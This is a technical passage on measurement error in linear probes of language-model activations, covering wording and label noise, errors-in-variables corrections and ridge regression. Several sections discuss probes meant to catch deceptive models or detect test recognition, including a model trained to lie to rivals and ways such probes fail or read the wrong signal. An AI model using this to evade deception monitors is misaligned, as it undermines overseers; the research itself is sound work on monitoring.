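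When the errors were near the end, a probe on the average of the last 16 activations lost 0.9 percentage points instead of 12. Averaging worked less well when the noise affected most of the positions. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the same probe lost 4.5 points and a nonlinear probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8, compared with 6.9 for the single-token probe.

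Training the single-token probe on mistyped prompts reduced its loss from 12 points to 3.7. The most effective fix, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points, was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and train a probe on the end of that text, where the effect of the typos had faded.

### The prompt as a source of noise

For many probes, the researcher also writes a prompt meant to bring out the concept. For example, to find out whether a model can recognise an evaluation, a researcher can average its activations on prompts that announce one, average them on prompts that look like ordinary use, and take the difference. There are many ways to announce an evaluation, and the choice matters a great deal.

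Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, with identical task text inside. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Checking reliability by splitting the tasks in half would therefore make the direction look nearly free of noise, because both halves share the framing.

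The framing also changed the conclusions about model size. Noël scored four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model by how well each direction separated test prompts from real user requests. Depending on the pair of framings, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

Here the items one wants to compare are models, so the signal is the variance between models, σ_m². With k framings and n sets of tasks, Noël's reliability is

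σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn))

where σ_mw² is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ_mi² is the same for tasks, and σ_res² is the remainder. More tasks shrink only the terms divided by n. For the Qwen2.5 models, the reliability with one pair of framings and one set of tasks was 0.018. With unlimited tasks it would reach 0.021, and with unlimited framings 0.54.

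Four models are very few for estimating the variance between models. Across the three model families Noël tested, the single-framing reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, far below the 0.80 that researchers usually want. In one family, OLMo-2, reaching 0.80 would take about ten framings.

Deception probes show a similar dependence. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to tell whether a system prompt had asked Gemma-2-9B to be honest or deceptive. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on other deception data. The layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages describe variance between probes, so they can't be converted into a ρ for the scores of individual statements.

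Some of this variation may not be noise. On one data set in which models lie under pressure, the standard prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues argue that different prompts capture different kinds of deception. If so, averaging over prompts would partly mix several concepts, and researchers would need to decide first which kind of deception to measure.

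### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

A probe can give consistent scores and still measure something other than the concept. This is systematic error, and reliability doesn't detect it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied in every test with a rival, then fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies only. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means its scores separated the two values of the bit almost perfectly but in reverse.

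With allies, the true bit T and the expected answer A are always equal, so we can't tell from the training data which one the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Suppose both are coded as ±1 and the score is 0.3T + 0.7A. With allies, A = T and the score is T, which looks like a perfect truth probe. With rivals, A = −T and the score is −0.4T, which has the wrong sign. Dividing by ρ would change the size of these scores but not their sign.

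Good results on held-out data don't rule this out if those data have the same flaw. For one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a newly fitted probe with one carried over from another prompt. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

The remedy is to collect data for which the candidate explanations make different predictions. Probes fitted on allies and rivals together reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Gemma-2-9B, but they had about twice as many training examples, so separating T from A may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so these probes may just read a copy of it. Someone trying to catch a deceptive model may also have no labelled lies to train on.

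Text leakage is a more common version of the problem, in which words or formatting predict the label and the probe picks up on them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. That is far worse than guessing, so the remaining text seems to have pushed the scores in the wrong direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes for recognising tests respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. On Noël's test data, a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993.

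Paraphrases can expose some of this. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction in five models. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original style of question and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. But paraphrases reveal only the cues they change. If every paraphrase of a test question is still multiple-choice, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will look highly reliable.

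### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are a separate problem from noisy activations. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, equally often, and annotators flip each one with probability p, regardless of the activation. A statement with true label z then has an average recorded label of

(1 − p)z + p(−z) = (1 − 2p)z

Randomly flipping a fraction p of the labels scales the covariance between activation and label by 1 − 2p and doesn't change the variance of the activation. In a large sample, this shrinks every least-squares weight by the same factor, so the direction of the probe stays the same. If 5% of the labels are wrong, for example, each weight shrinks by 10%. If activation noise has already shrunk the average score to ρz, training on these labels shrinks it further to (1 − 2p)ρz. Dividing by 1 − 2p undoes the extra shrinkage if p is known, for example from having experts relabel a random sample.

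Wrong labels in the test set make a probe look worse than it is. An AUROC of A becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2p)(A − 0.5)

so with 10% of the labels wrong, even a perfect probe scores 0.9. None of this holds if the errors follow a pattern. If annotators mark popular misconceptions as true, the probe learns to detect what annotators believe, and rescaling doesn't help.

In small samples, random label errors can also distort the probe's direction, because a probe with many weights fits the mistakes. Wang and Zhang (2026) showed this in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* by training linear classifiers on image-recognition networks, using 5,000 images in ten categories and deliberately mislabelling some of them. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 88.8% to 49.0% for EfficientNet-B0, a network that represents each image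 with 1,280 numbers.

Wang and Zhang avoided most of this loss by training the classifier on only the first 60 or so principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Accuracy recovered to 85.0%. The first 40 components held over 98% of the differences between the class averages, so the remaining directions mainly let the classifier fit wrong labels. Random projections to fewer dimensions also helped, but less.

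A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better still. When Wang and Zhang used 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the settings, a tuned penalty on all the activations gave 85.9%, compared with 84.1% for the best number of components. The tuned penalty did better in all six comparisons across three networks. But like the ridge penalty, it shrinks the scores further.

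## Correcting the probe's weights with errors-in-variables regression

Errors-in-variables regression aims to recover the weights that least squares would give if the activations had no noise. It can change the weights relative to one another, whereas dividing a shrunken score by its reliability corrects the scale by multiplying every weight by the same factor.

The model is the one for a single noisy predictor, with lists in place of single numbers:

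y = βᵀx* + ε

x = x* + u

Here x is the whole activation, x* is the part we want to keep, and u is the noise, with covariance Σ. If the noise comes from wording, x* is a statement's activation averaged over all its wordings. The concept value is y, and β is the vector of weights that relate y to x*.

### Subtracting the noise covariance

As before, noise leaves cov(x, y) unchanged but turns Var(x*) into Var(x*) + Σ. If we have an estimate of Σ, for example from paraphrases, we can subtract it from Var(x) before inverting:

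β̂ = (Var(x) − Σ)⁻¹ cov(x, y)

This is the moment correction, where moments are averages of squares and products. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, start from the same formula and point out that the sample values of Var(x) − Σ and cov(x, y) are unbiased estimates of the noise-free variance and covariance.

For example, suppose there are two entries and y = x₁* + x₂*, where x₁* and x₂* are independent with variance 1, and noise of variance 1 affects only the first entry. The observed entries have variances 2 and 1, and each has a covariance of 1 with y, so least squares gives the weights (1/2, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). Subtracting the noise variance from the first entry's variance reduces it from 2 to 1, and the weights become (1, 1), the true weights. Rescaling the least-squares weights couldn't have corrected them, because no multiple of (0.5,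 1) equals (1, 1).

The correction only works if some variation other than the concept is left after the subtraction. In the earlier example with a = (1, 1) and noise of variance 2 in each entry, Var(h) has 3s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a matrix of four 1s, which has no inverse. Any two weights that add up to 1 would recover z perfectly from noise-free activations, so there is no single set of true weights. Of these pairs, the unshrunk score uses (0.5, 0.5), which gives the least noise. The same problem occurs whenever everything except the concept counts as noise. Correcting the weights therefore makes sense only if noise is defined more narrowly, for example as wording noise, so that stable differences between statements remain in x*.

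### Better weights, worse predictions

On equally noisy data, the true weights predict y less well than the least-squares weights. In the two-entry example, the squared correlation between the predictions and y (R²) is 0.75 for least squares and 0.67 for the true weights. The gap in mean squared error is larger, 0.5 for least squares against 1 for the true weights, because the true weights pass all of the first entry's noise into the prediction.

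As with a single predictor, the least-squares fit already gives the best predictions on data with the same noise, so correcting the weights can improve predictions only if the noise changes between fitting and use.

Suppose we fit the probe on one wording per statement, but later average each activation over many paraphrases, which removes almost all the noise. Or suppose the wording of users' statements varies much more than the wording in the training set, and the noise variance rises from 1 to 4. The table gives R² in each case.

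| Noise variance in use | Least squares (0.5, 1) | True weights (1, 1) | Best weights for this noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | (1, 1): 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | (0.5, 1): 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | (0.2, 1): 0.60 |

The true weights beat the original least-squares weights only if the noise variance falls below 0.4. With more noise than in training, they are the worst of the three options. But knowing the noise covariance before and after the change is enough to find the best weights without any new labels:

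w = (Var(x) − Σ_old + Σ_new)⁻¹ cov(x, y)

For the last row, the first entry's variance becomes 2 − 1 + 4 = 5, which gives a weight of 1/5. This assumes only the noise has changed. If the new statements are about different topics, Var(x*) may have changed too.

### Why a single weight can grow or change sign

With one predictor, classical noise always pulls the slope toward zero. With several correlated predictors, it still pulls the average score at a given y toward zero, but it doesn't necessarily do the same to each individual weight.

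Now suppose x₁* and x₂* have a correlation of 0.8 and y = x₁* − 0.3x₂*. As before, both have variance 1 and only the first entry has noise, also with variance 1. Least squares gives the weights (0.26, 0.29). The first weight is about a quarter of its true value, and the second is +0.29 instead of −0.3.

The second entry gets a positive weight because it carries information about x₁*. When noise makes the first entry a poor measure of x₁*, least squares partly replaces it with the second. If r is the correlation and v is the noise variance, the two weights are

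w₁ = β₁(1 − r²) / (1 − r² + v)

w₂ = β₂ + r(β₁ − w₁)

In the example, the first weight falls by 0.74 and the second gains 0.8 times that, or 0.59. If the second entry's true weight were 0, its fitted weight would be 0.59, more than twice the first entry's, even though only the first entry would matter. So when activations are noisy, the size or sign of a probe's weight on one entry is weak evidence of how that entry relates to the concept.

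The moment correction recovers (1, −0.3), but it is sensitive to errors in the noise estimate. If we subtract a noise variance of s, the corrected first weight is 0.36/(1.36 − s). The correct value, s = 1, gives a weight of 1, while s = 1.2 gives 2.25 and s = 1.5 gives −2.6. When the noise variance is estimated from 200 pairs of wordings, a 20% error is two standard errors.

The 1.36 in this formula is the part of the first entry's variance that the second entry can't predict. As s approaches 1.36, the weight grows without limit. When many entries overlap, the other entries predict most of x₁*, and the unpredictable part shrinks until it is barely larger than the noise. Even a small overestimate of the noise can then ruin the weights.

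### Deming regression

The moment correction needs the variance of the noise in x. When there is one predictor, Deming regression needs only the ratio of the noise variances in y and x:

δ = σ_ε² / σ_u²

Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, derives the method by treating the true value of each case as one more unknown. The fit chooses the slope β and all the true values x* to minimise the sum, over all cases, of

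(x − x*)²/σ_u² + (y − βx*)²/σ_ε²

The first term keeps each estimated true value close to the measured x, and the second keeps it consistent with the measured y. For a given slope, the best estimate is a weighted average of x and y/β, which is the value of x* that y would imply. The weights are δ/(δ + β²) and β²/(δ + β²), so the less noisy source counts for more. Putting these estimates back into the sum leaves a quadratic equation for the slope. Its solution is

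β̂ = [S_yy − δS_xx + √((S_yy − δS_xx)² + 4δS_xy²)] / (2S_xy)

where S_xx and S_yy are the sums of squares of the centred variables and S_xy is the sum of their products.

In the earlier example, β, var(x*), var(u) and var(ε) are all 1. The per-case values are S_xx = 2, S_yy = 2 and S_xy = 1, so least squares gives a slope of 0.5. With δ = 1, the Deming slope is √4/2 = 1, the true value of β. As the noise in x goes to zero, δ goes to infinity and the Deming slope approaches the least-squares slope.

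The corrected slope is less stable than the attenuated one. In one of Ting's simulated data sets, the true slope was 1.5 and the noise in x was as large as the spread of the true values. Least squares gave 0.67 and Deming regression gave 1.31. Across repeated simulations, the median Deming slope stayed close to 1.5, while the least-squares slopes fell further below it as the noise increased. If the noise differs between cases, the quadratic no longer applies, but one can solve for the slope numerically.

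The ratio δ is hard to estimate for a probe. The formula treats all the scatter of y around the line as noise of known size, but mislabelling is only one source of that scatter. A concept value may also depend on things the activation entry doesn't carry. Suppose we relabel some cases and find a label noise of 0.25, while the total scatter in the example is 1. Using δ = 0.25 gives a slope of 1.65 instead of 1. Ting cites Carroll and Ruppert's 1996 warning that orthogonal regression, which is Deming regression with δ = 1, typically overestimates the slope when the user ignores this kind of scatter. The moment correction avoids this problem because it doesn't use the variance of y, so it is the safer method if paraphrases provide an estimate of the noise in x.

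### Total least squares

Total least squares extends orthogonal regression to several predictors. It measures the perpendicular distance from each point to the fitted plane, whereas ordinary least squares measures the distance along the y-axis. The method suits data in which y and every entry of x have independent noise of the same variance.

de Groen (1996), in *An Introduction to Total Least Squares*, shows how to compute the solution. Centre the data and put the activations and the target side by side in one matrix, (X | −y), with one row per example. Then find the direction in which the rows of this matrix vary least, which is the right singular vector with the smallest singular value. Dividing that vector by its last component gives the weights.

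We can also write the result as a moment correction. If s is the smallest singular value, then

w = (XᵀX − s²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Total least squares estimates the noise variance from the data as s²/n, where n is the number of examples, and subtracts it from every entry's variance. This requires no paraphrases, but it relies heavily on the assumption that every entry is equally noisy. In the first two-entry example, where only the first entry is noisy, the method subtracts 0.198 from both variances and gives the weights (0.55, 1.25). The noisy entry's weight barely improves, and the clean entry's weight, which was correct, is now 25% too large.

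de Groen also describes a version that "freezes" the columns known to be exact. Freezing the second entry gives (0.62, 1). The first weight is still too small because the method assumes that y is as noisy as x₁, when in this example y has no noise at all.

The solution may also not be unique, or may not exist. If the data are the four corners of a square centred on the origin, every line through the origin fits equally well, whereas ordinary least squares gives the horizontal one. If the last component of the singular vector is zero, no weights exist, because computing them requires dividing by that component.

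### LatentNN

The idea behind Deming regression also works for nonlinear models. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting's paper on correcting attenuation in astronomy, replaces the slope with a neural network f and calls the method LatentNN. The training procedure adjusts the network and an estimate x̂ of every noise-free input together, to minimise the sum over all cases of

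(y − f(x̂))²/σ_y² + (x − x̂)²/σ_x²

Each x̂ starts at the observed input and changes during training. A penalty on the network's weights keeps the network from overfitting to the estimated inputs. The method adds N × p unknowns for N examples with p entries each.

Ting measured attenuation by the slope from regressing the predictions on the true values, so 1 means no attenuation. The simplest test had 1,000 training examples and a true relationship of y = 2x. With as much noise as signal, an ordinary network with two hidden layers had a slope of about 0.5, the same as linear regression. LatentNN had a slope of about 1, though its results varied more between runs as the noise increased.

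The second test resembles a probe more closely. One hidden quantity drove all the inputs, as in h = az + e, and each input had independent noise of the same variance. With 10 or 30 inputs, LatentNN's slope was close to 1 when the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 2, and about 0.9 when the ratio was 1. With only three inputs and a ratio of 1, the slope was 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary network.

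The third test used simulated spectra to predict how rich a star is in heavy elements. With 10 or 30 wavelengths, LatentNN's slope stayed at about 0.95 or higher, even when the noise was 10% of the star's brightness. At that noise level, the ordinary network's slope with 10 wavelengths was about 0.5. With three wavelengths, the slope was 0.5 for LatentNN and 0.2 for the ordinary network.

This is good evidence that the method removes attenuation when the noise is known. It is weaker evidence about how much better LatentNN is than an ordinary network, because Ting chose LatentNN's penalty to give the highest slope on validation data but the ordinary network's penalty to give the smallest error. The choice of penalty probably made little difference, since LatentNN's slope stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 when the penalty varied a thousandfold in the one-input test.

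A slope of 1 also doesn't mean smaller errors. In the one-input test with equal noise and signal, the true line y = 2x has twice the mean squared error of the attenuated line.

LatentNN is hard to use on language-model activations for several reasons. Ting recommends it for about 10 to 100 informative inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2, while an activation has thousands of entries, many of which may carry almost no signal. The user has to supply both noise levels, and overestimating the noise in x can make the method overcorrect. Ting gives formulas for correlated noise and for yes-or-no labels, which most probes would need, but tests the method only with independent noise and numerical targets.

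### More entries than examples

Probes often have more activation entries than training examples. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution, and errors-in-variables methods run into further trouble.

When the activations have more entries than there are training examples, total least squares estimates the noise variance as zero, however noisy the activations are, and so subtracts nothing. With 4,000 entries and 500 examples, for instance, some weighted sum of the entries matches y exactly in the training data, which makes the smallest singular value zero, and the noise estimate with it. De Groen excludes this case by requiring more rows (examples) than columns (entries).

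The moment correction subtracts too much noise variance when there are fewer examples than activation entries. With 500 examples and 4,000 entries, the activations vary in at most 500 directions, so the sample variance in the remaining 3,500 is zero. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, subtracting it leaves a variance of −σ² in those 3,500 directions. Loh and Wainwright give the number of such directions as p − n for p entries and n examples. A matrix with both positive and negative variances is called indefinite.

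If the corrected covariance matrix has a negative variance along some direction, the corrected squared error has no minimum, because making the weights larger along that direction lowers the error without limit. The formula for β̂ may still return weights, since an indefinite matrix can have an inverse, but they don't minimise the corrected error.

This can happen even with more examples than entries. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as entries. Random-matrix theory predicts that the noise's sample variance will be about 0.09 in the direction where it is smallest. If x* hardly varies in that direction, subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves about −0.91.

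Loh and Wainwright solve the problem by assuming that only a few of the true weights are nonzero. They cap the sum of the absolute weights, which stops the weights from growing without limit, and prove that a simple gradient method then gets close to the best solution with high probability. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Measurement Error Models* (2020) describes another method, CoCoLasso (2017), which replaces the indefinite matrix with the nearest one that has no negative variances. CoCoLasso also favours solutions with few nonzero weights. This is reasonable in genetics, where only a handful of genes may matter, but a concept in a language model can be spread over a large share of the entries.

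One could instead reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components before correcting, as Wang and Zhang did to limit the effect of wrong labels. With 60 components, Σ has 1,830 distinct entries instead of 8 million, and one can estimate it by projecting the differences between paraphrases onto the same components. However, this loses any part of the concept outside those components. Judging from the algebra, this seems like the most practical way to apply the moment correction to a probe, but that has not been tested.

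### Ridge regression does the opposite

The usual remedy for unstable weights is ridge regression. It adds a constant to the diagonal of XᵀX, which makes the matrix invertible even when it otherwise wouldn't be (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). This reduces the variance of the weights but introduces some bias (*High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, 2026).

Total least squares subtracts from the diagonal instead. *Robust Least Squares for Quantized Data Matrices* (2020) calls this effect "deregularizing" and cites the resulting instability as a reason the method is unpopular. In the first two-entry example, the weights are (0.33, 0.5) after adding 1 to both variances, (0.5, 1) after adding nothing, and (1, 1) after subtracting the noise.

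Combining the two methods differs from ridge regression alone only if the noise variance differs between entries or the noise is correlated across them, so that Σ isn't a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, the subtraction and the penalty offset each other. For example, subtracting 1 and then adding 1.5 for stability is the same as ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5.

Some researchers deliberately add random noise to the training inputs, which in a linear fit acts like a ridge penalty and makes the attenuation worse. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* argues that this practice leaves the attenuation unchanged, but with one predictor and equal noise and signal variance, adding the same amount of noise again lowers the slope from 0.50 to 0.33 of its true value.

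### Probes that predict but do not steer

Besides the argument from stability, there is experimental evidence that ridge regression finds directions closer to the ones a network uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes with and without a ridge penalty, then changed the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the network's output changed as it should. They compared the probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the results of such interventions.

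Their first test used a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. The probes estimated these three probabilities from the transformer's activations, and the researchers could calculate exactly how the output should respond to any change in the probabilities. They fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error.

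In the second test, they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They read the 4,096-entry activation at the end of each name and looked at which decade the model predicted. To test a direction, they replaced one person's activation along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its prediction should move toward the other person's decade.

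| Network | Method | Error in predicting the concept | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
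| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(All errors are mean squared errors. DAS isn't a probe, so its prediction error comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.)

In both networks, the least-squares probe predicted the concept best on the data used to fit it, but changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the error after this intervention was the same as with no intervention, whereas changing the activations along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error.

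Emneby and colleagues explain this by looking at each principal component of the activations separately. The probe's weight on a component is

w = cov / (σ_v² + k/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the concept, σ_v² is its variance, k is the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares has k = 0, so a tiny covariance can produce a large weight if the variance is tinier still.

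Suppose a component has a variance of 0.0001 and no real connection to a concept whose variance is 1. With 8,000 examples, chance alone would typically produce a covariance of about 0.00011. Least squares divides this by 0.0001 and gives a weight of about 1.1. The penalty of 10,000 that worked best for Llama-2-7B raises the denominator to about 1.25, which reduces the weight to about 0.00009. In the actual data, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

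Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. When the researchers fitted the Llama-2-7B probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error was 0.27 and 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet it had no effect on the output. A probe can therefore pick up a real and repeatable relationship that the network doesn't use.

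The ridge results depend on the choice of penalty. Emneby and colleagues picked the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention, so the ridge probes were partly tuned to the test on which they did well. Raising the penalty too far made the intervention results worse again. The study also covers only one language model and no logistic probes, which are the most common kind.

Errors-in-variables correction would probably make a probe do even worse under intervention, unless one removed the low-variance directions first. This is an inference, because Emneby and colleagues didn't test corrected probes. The moment correction lowers the same denominator that ridge regression raises, so a corrected probe would rely even more on low-variance directions. For example, subtracting a noise variance of 0.00009 from the component with variance 0.0001 raises its weight from about 1.1 to about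 11.

A better estimate of Σ might not help either. The small transformer's probe failed even without sampling error, because the concept really was related to directions that had no effect on the network's output. Errors-in-variables regression estimates how the concept relates to noise-free activations, and that relationship can include such directions.

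## Modelling activations with probabilistic regression

Errors-in-variables regression keeps the activation as the predictor and corrects for its noise. The alternative is to make the activation the outcome, where its noise doesn't bias the slope, and then use Bayes' rule to infer the concept value from an activation. This doesn't automatically remove the attenuation, because the usual Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean, is the same shrunken score that least squares gives.

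### From the concept to the activation and back

The model h = az + e already has the activation as its outcome, so we fit it by regressing each entry of h on z. The slope for entry j, cov(h_j, z)/σ_z², estimates that entry of a without attenuation. The covariance of the residuals estimates Σ. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimate of a is half the difference between the class averages.

The labels are now the predictor, so their noise matters more. If human raters supply a graded concept value with classical error and a reliability of 0.8, every entry of the vector a will be 20% too small, although the same error wouldn't bias the weights of an ordinary probe. The unshrunk scores, which get their scale from a, will then be 25% too large.

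To go back from h to z, suppose that e is normal and that z is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_z². This assumed distribution of z is the prior. The likelihood of a value z is the probability density of the observed activation if the concept value were z. Its logarithm is

log p(h | z) = z aᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½qz² + terms without z

and it peaks at

aᵀΣ⁻¹h / q

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and it equals the unshrunk score. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which subtracts z²/(2σ_z²) from the logarithm. The result is the posterior distribution of z, which is normal with mean

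aᵀΣ⁻¹h / (q + 1/σ_z²) = σ_z²aᵀΣ⁻¹h / (1 + σ_z²q)

The posterior mean equals the least-squares score because both minimise the expected squared error. It is ρ times the maximum-likelihood estimate. Drawing random values from the posterior instead of taking its mean doesn't remove the attenuation. The draws have the right overall variance, σ_z², but their average at a given z is still ρz.

The Bayesian version adds an error bar. The posterior variance is 1/(q + 1/σ_z²), which equals (1 − ρ)σ_z². In the earlier example, with a = (1, 1), noise of variance 2 in each entry and σ_z² = 1, an activation of (2, 1) gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 1, and a posterior mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

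If Σ is the same for every case, so is the error bar. It becomes more useful when some cases are noisier than others. Suppose a second statement has the same activation but comes from a kind of text with four times the noise variance. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is still 1.5, now with a standard error of 2, while its posterior mean drops to 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.89. (Unequal shrinkage like this can also change how the cases rank.)

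The prior is also explicit, so one can change it without refitting. If the new statements have an average z of −1 instead of 0, the posterior mean for the activation (2, 1) falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A least-squares probe would still give 0.75, because its weights and intercept incorporate the training distribution.

### Which noise each method models

Many probes go by the name "Bayesian" or "probabilistic", but some of them model no activation noise at all.

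| Method | What varies at random | What the method takes as exact |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Activations around their class average | Labels |
| Factor analysis | Each activation entry, independently, with its own noise variance | Nothing (it uses no labels) |
| Probabilistic PCA | Each activation entry, independently, with one shared noise variance | Nothing (it uses no labels) |
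| Bayesian linear regression | Labels, and the probe's weights | Activations |
| Gaussian process probe | Labels, and the classifier | Activations |

**Linear discriminant analysis** is the Gaussian model with only two possible concept values. It treats all variation within a class as noise, with the same covariance in both classes. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each label, and in the two-entry example these match the shrunken probabilities from logistic regression.

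**Factor analysis** fits a similar equation without labels. It models the activation as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise that is independent across entries, so it attributes variation shared by several entries to the factors. If topic moves hundreds of entries together, factor analysis treats topic as signal, and a reliability computed from the fitted model will be too high for anyone who counts topic as noise. The concept also may not match any single factor, so interpreting the factors still requires labels.

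**Probabilistic PCA** further assumes, as total least squares does, that every entry is equally noisy, so its factors lie along the leading principal components. If the activations have variance λ along a component and the noise variance is σ², the reliability of the score on that component is (λ − σ²)/λ. For example, it is 0.8 when λ = 5 and σ² = 1.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive another model that needs no labels. They assume, among other things, that a text almost completely determines the concepts behind it. Under these assumptions, the activations of a model trained to predict the next token are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's values given the text. If this is right, a linear readout recovers how strongly the text supports a concept value, and two true statements can have different scores even without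 noise. The equation has no noise term, so it provides no estimate of reliability either.

**Bayesian linear regression** keeps the activation as the predictor. It assumes z = wᵀh + ε and puts a prior on the weights w, usually normal with mean 0. With such a normal prior, the posterior mean of the weights is the ridge solution, with a penalty equal to the label-noise variance divided by the prior variance of a weight. It therefore shrinks the scores more than least squares does. With more data, the posterior narrows around the attenuated weights. To avoid the attenuation, one has to add the noise-free activations to the model as unknowns, as LatentNN does.

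**Gaussian process probes** put a probability distribution over classifiers. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, start from a prior over functions that turn an activation into the probability of a positive label, then update it on a few labelled examples. With the similarity measure they chose, each function computes a linear score with normally distributed weights and converts that score into a probability with a logistic curve. They explicitly treat activations as fixed, so that the method works for inputs from any distribution.

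The probe separates uncertainty caused by a lack of examples, which more data can fix, from uncertainty caused by a fuzzy concept. For instance, about 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, and the probe gave 57% with high confidence. For "blicket", a made-up word with very few examples, it gave 91% with much lower confidence.

Neither kind of uncertainty accounts for noise in the activations. If rewording an input shifts its activation, the probe treats the paraphrase as a different input. When noise makes the activations for true and false statements overlap, the overlap looks like fuzziness in the labels. Wang and colleagues tested the probe only on images, where they could control the fuzziness by adding label noise.

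### How much of an activation a concept explains

The reversed regression is useful even without the second step back to z. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how much of the variation in activations each feature explains. They call the method the Encoding Probe, in contrast to the usual decoding probe, and don't present it as a correction for attenuation.

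They studied the text model BERT and three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one trained further on speech recognition, and one that they trained to identify speakers. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression from a large set of features to the activations. For the speech models, the features described the sound, the phonetics, the speaker, the words and the syntax. They then removed one group of features at a time, refitted the regression, and measured how much the unexplained share of variance rose on held-out data.

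The results differed sharply from those of decoding probes. In the best layers of the original wav2vec2, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing the speaker from the features raised the unexplained variance less than removing the phonetic or acoustic features did. In the top layers of the version trained to identify speakers, the phonetic features explained almost none of the variance, although a decoding probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers.

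This is possible because decoding depends on the signal strength q, which compares the concept's effect with the noise in the best direction, while explained variance compares the effect with the total variance. Suppose a concept with variance 1 moves one entry out of 1,000, by one unit. If the noise in that entry has variance 0.01 and the other entries have variance 1, then q is 100 and ρ is 0.99, but the concept explains only 0.1% of the total variance.

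Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes for syntax merely detect which word is present. Removing either the word features or the syntactic features raised the unexplained variance, though removing the word features raised it more. They conclude that syntax contributes something of its own. Measurement error weakens this conclusion a little, because the word features come from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and these vectors measure the word imperfectly. Just as a clean activation entry picks up weight from a noisy one, the syntactic features may get credit for whatever the word vectors miss. Shen and colleagues also advise caution in ranking the feature groups, because a group with more or richer features tends to explain more.

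### When a concept follows a curve

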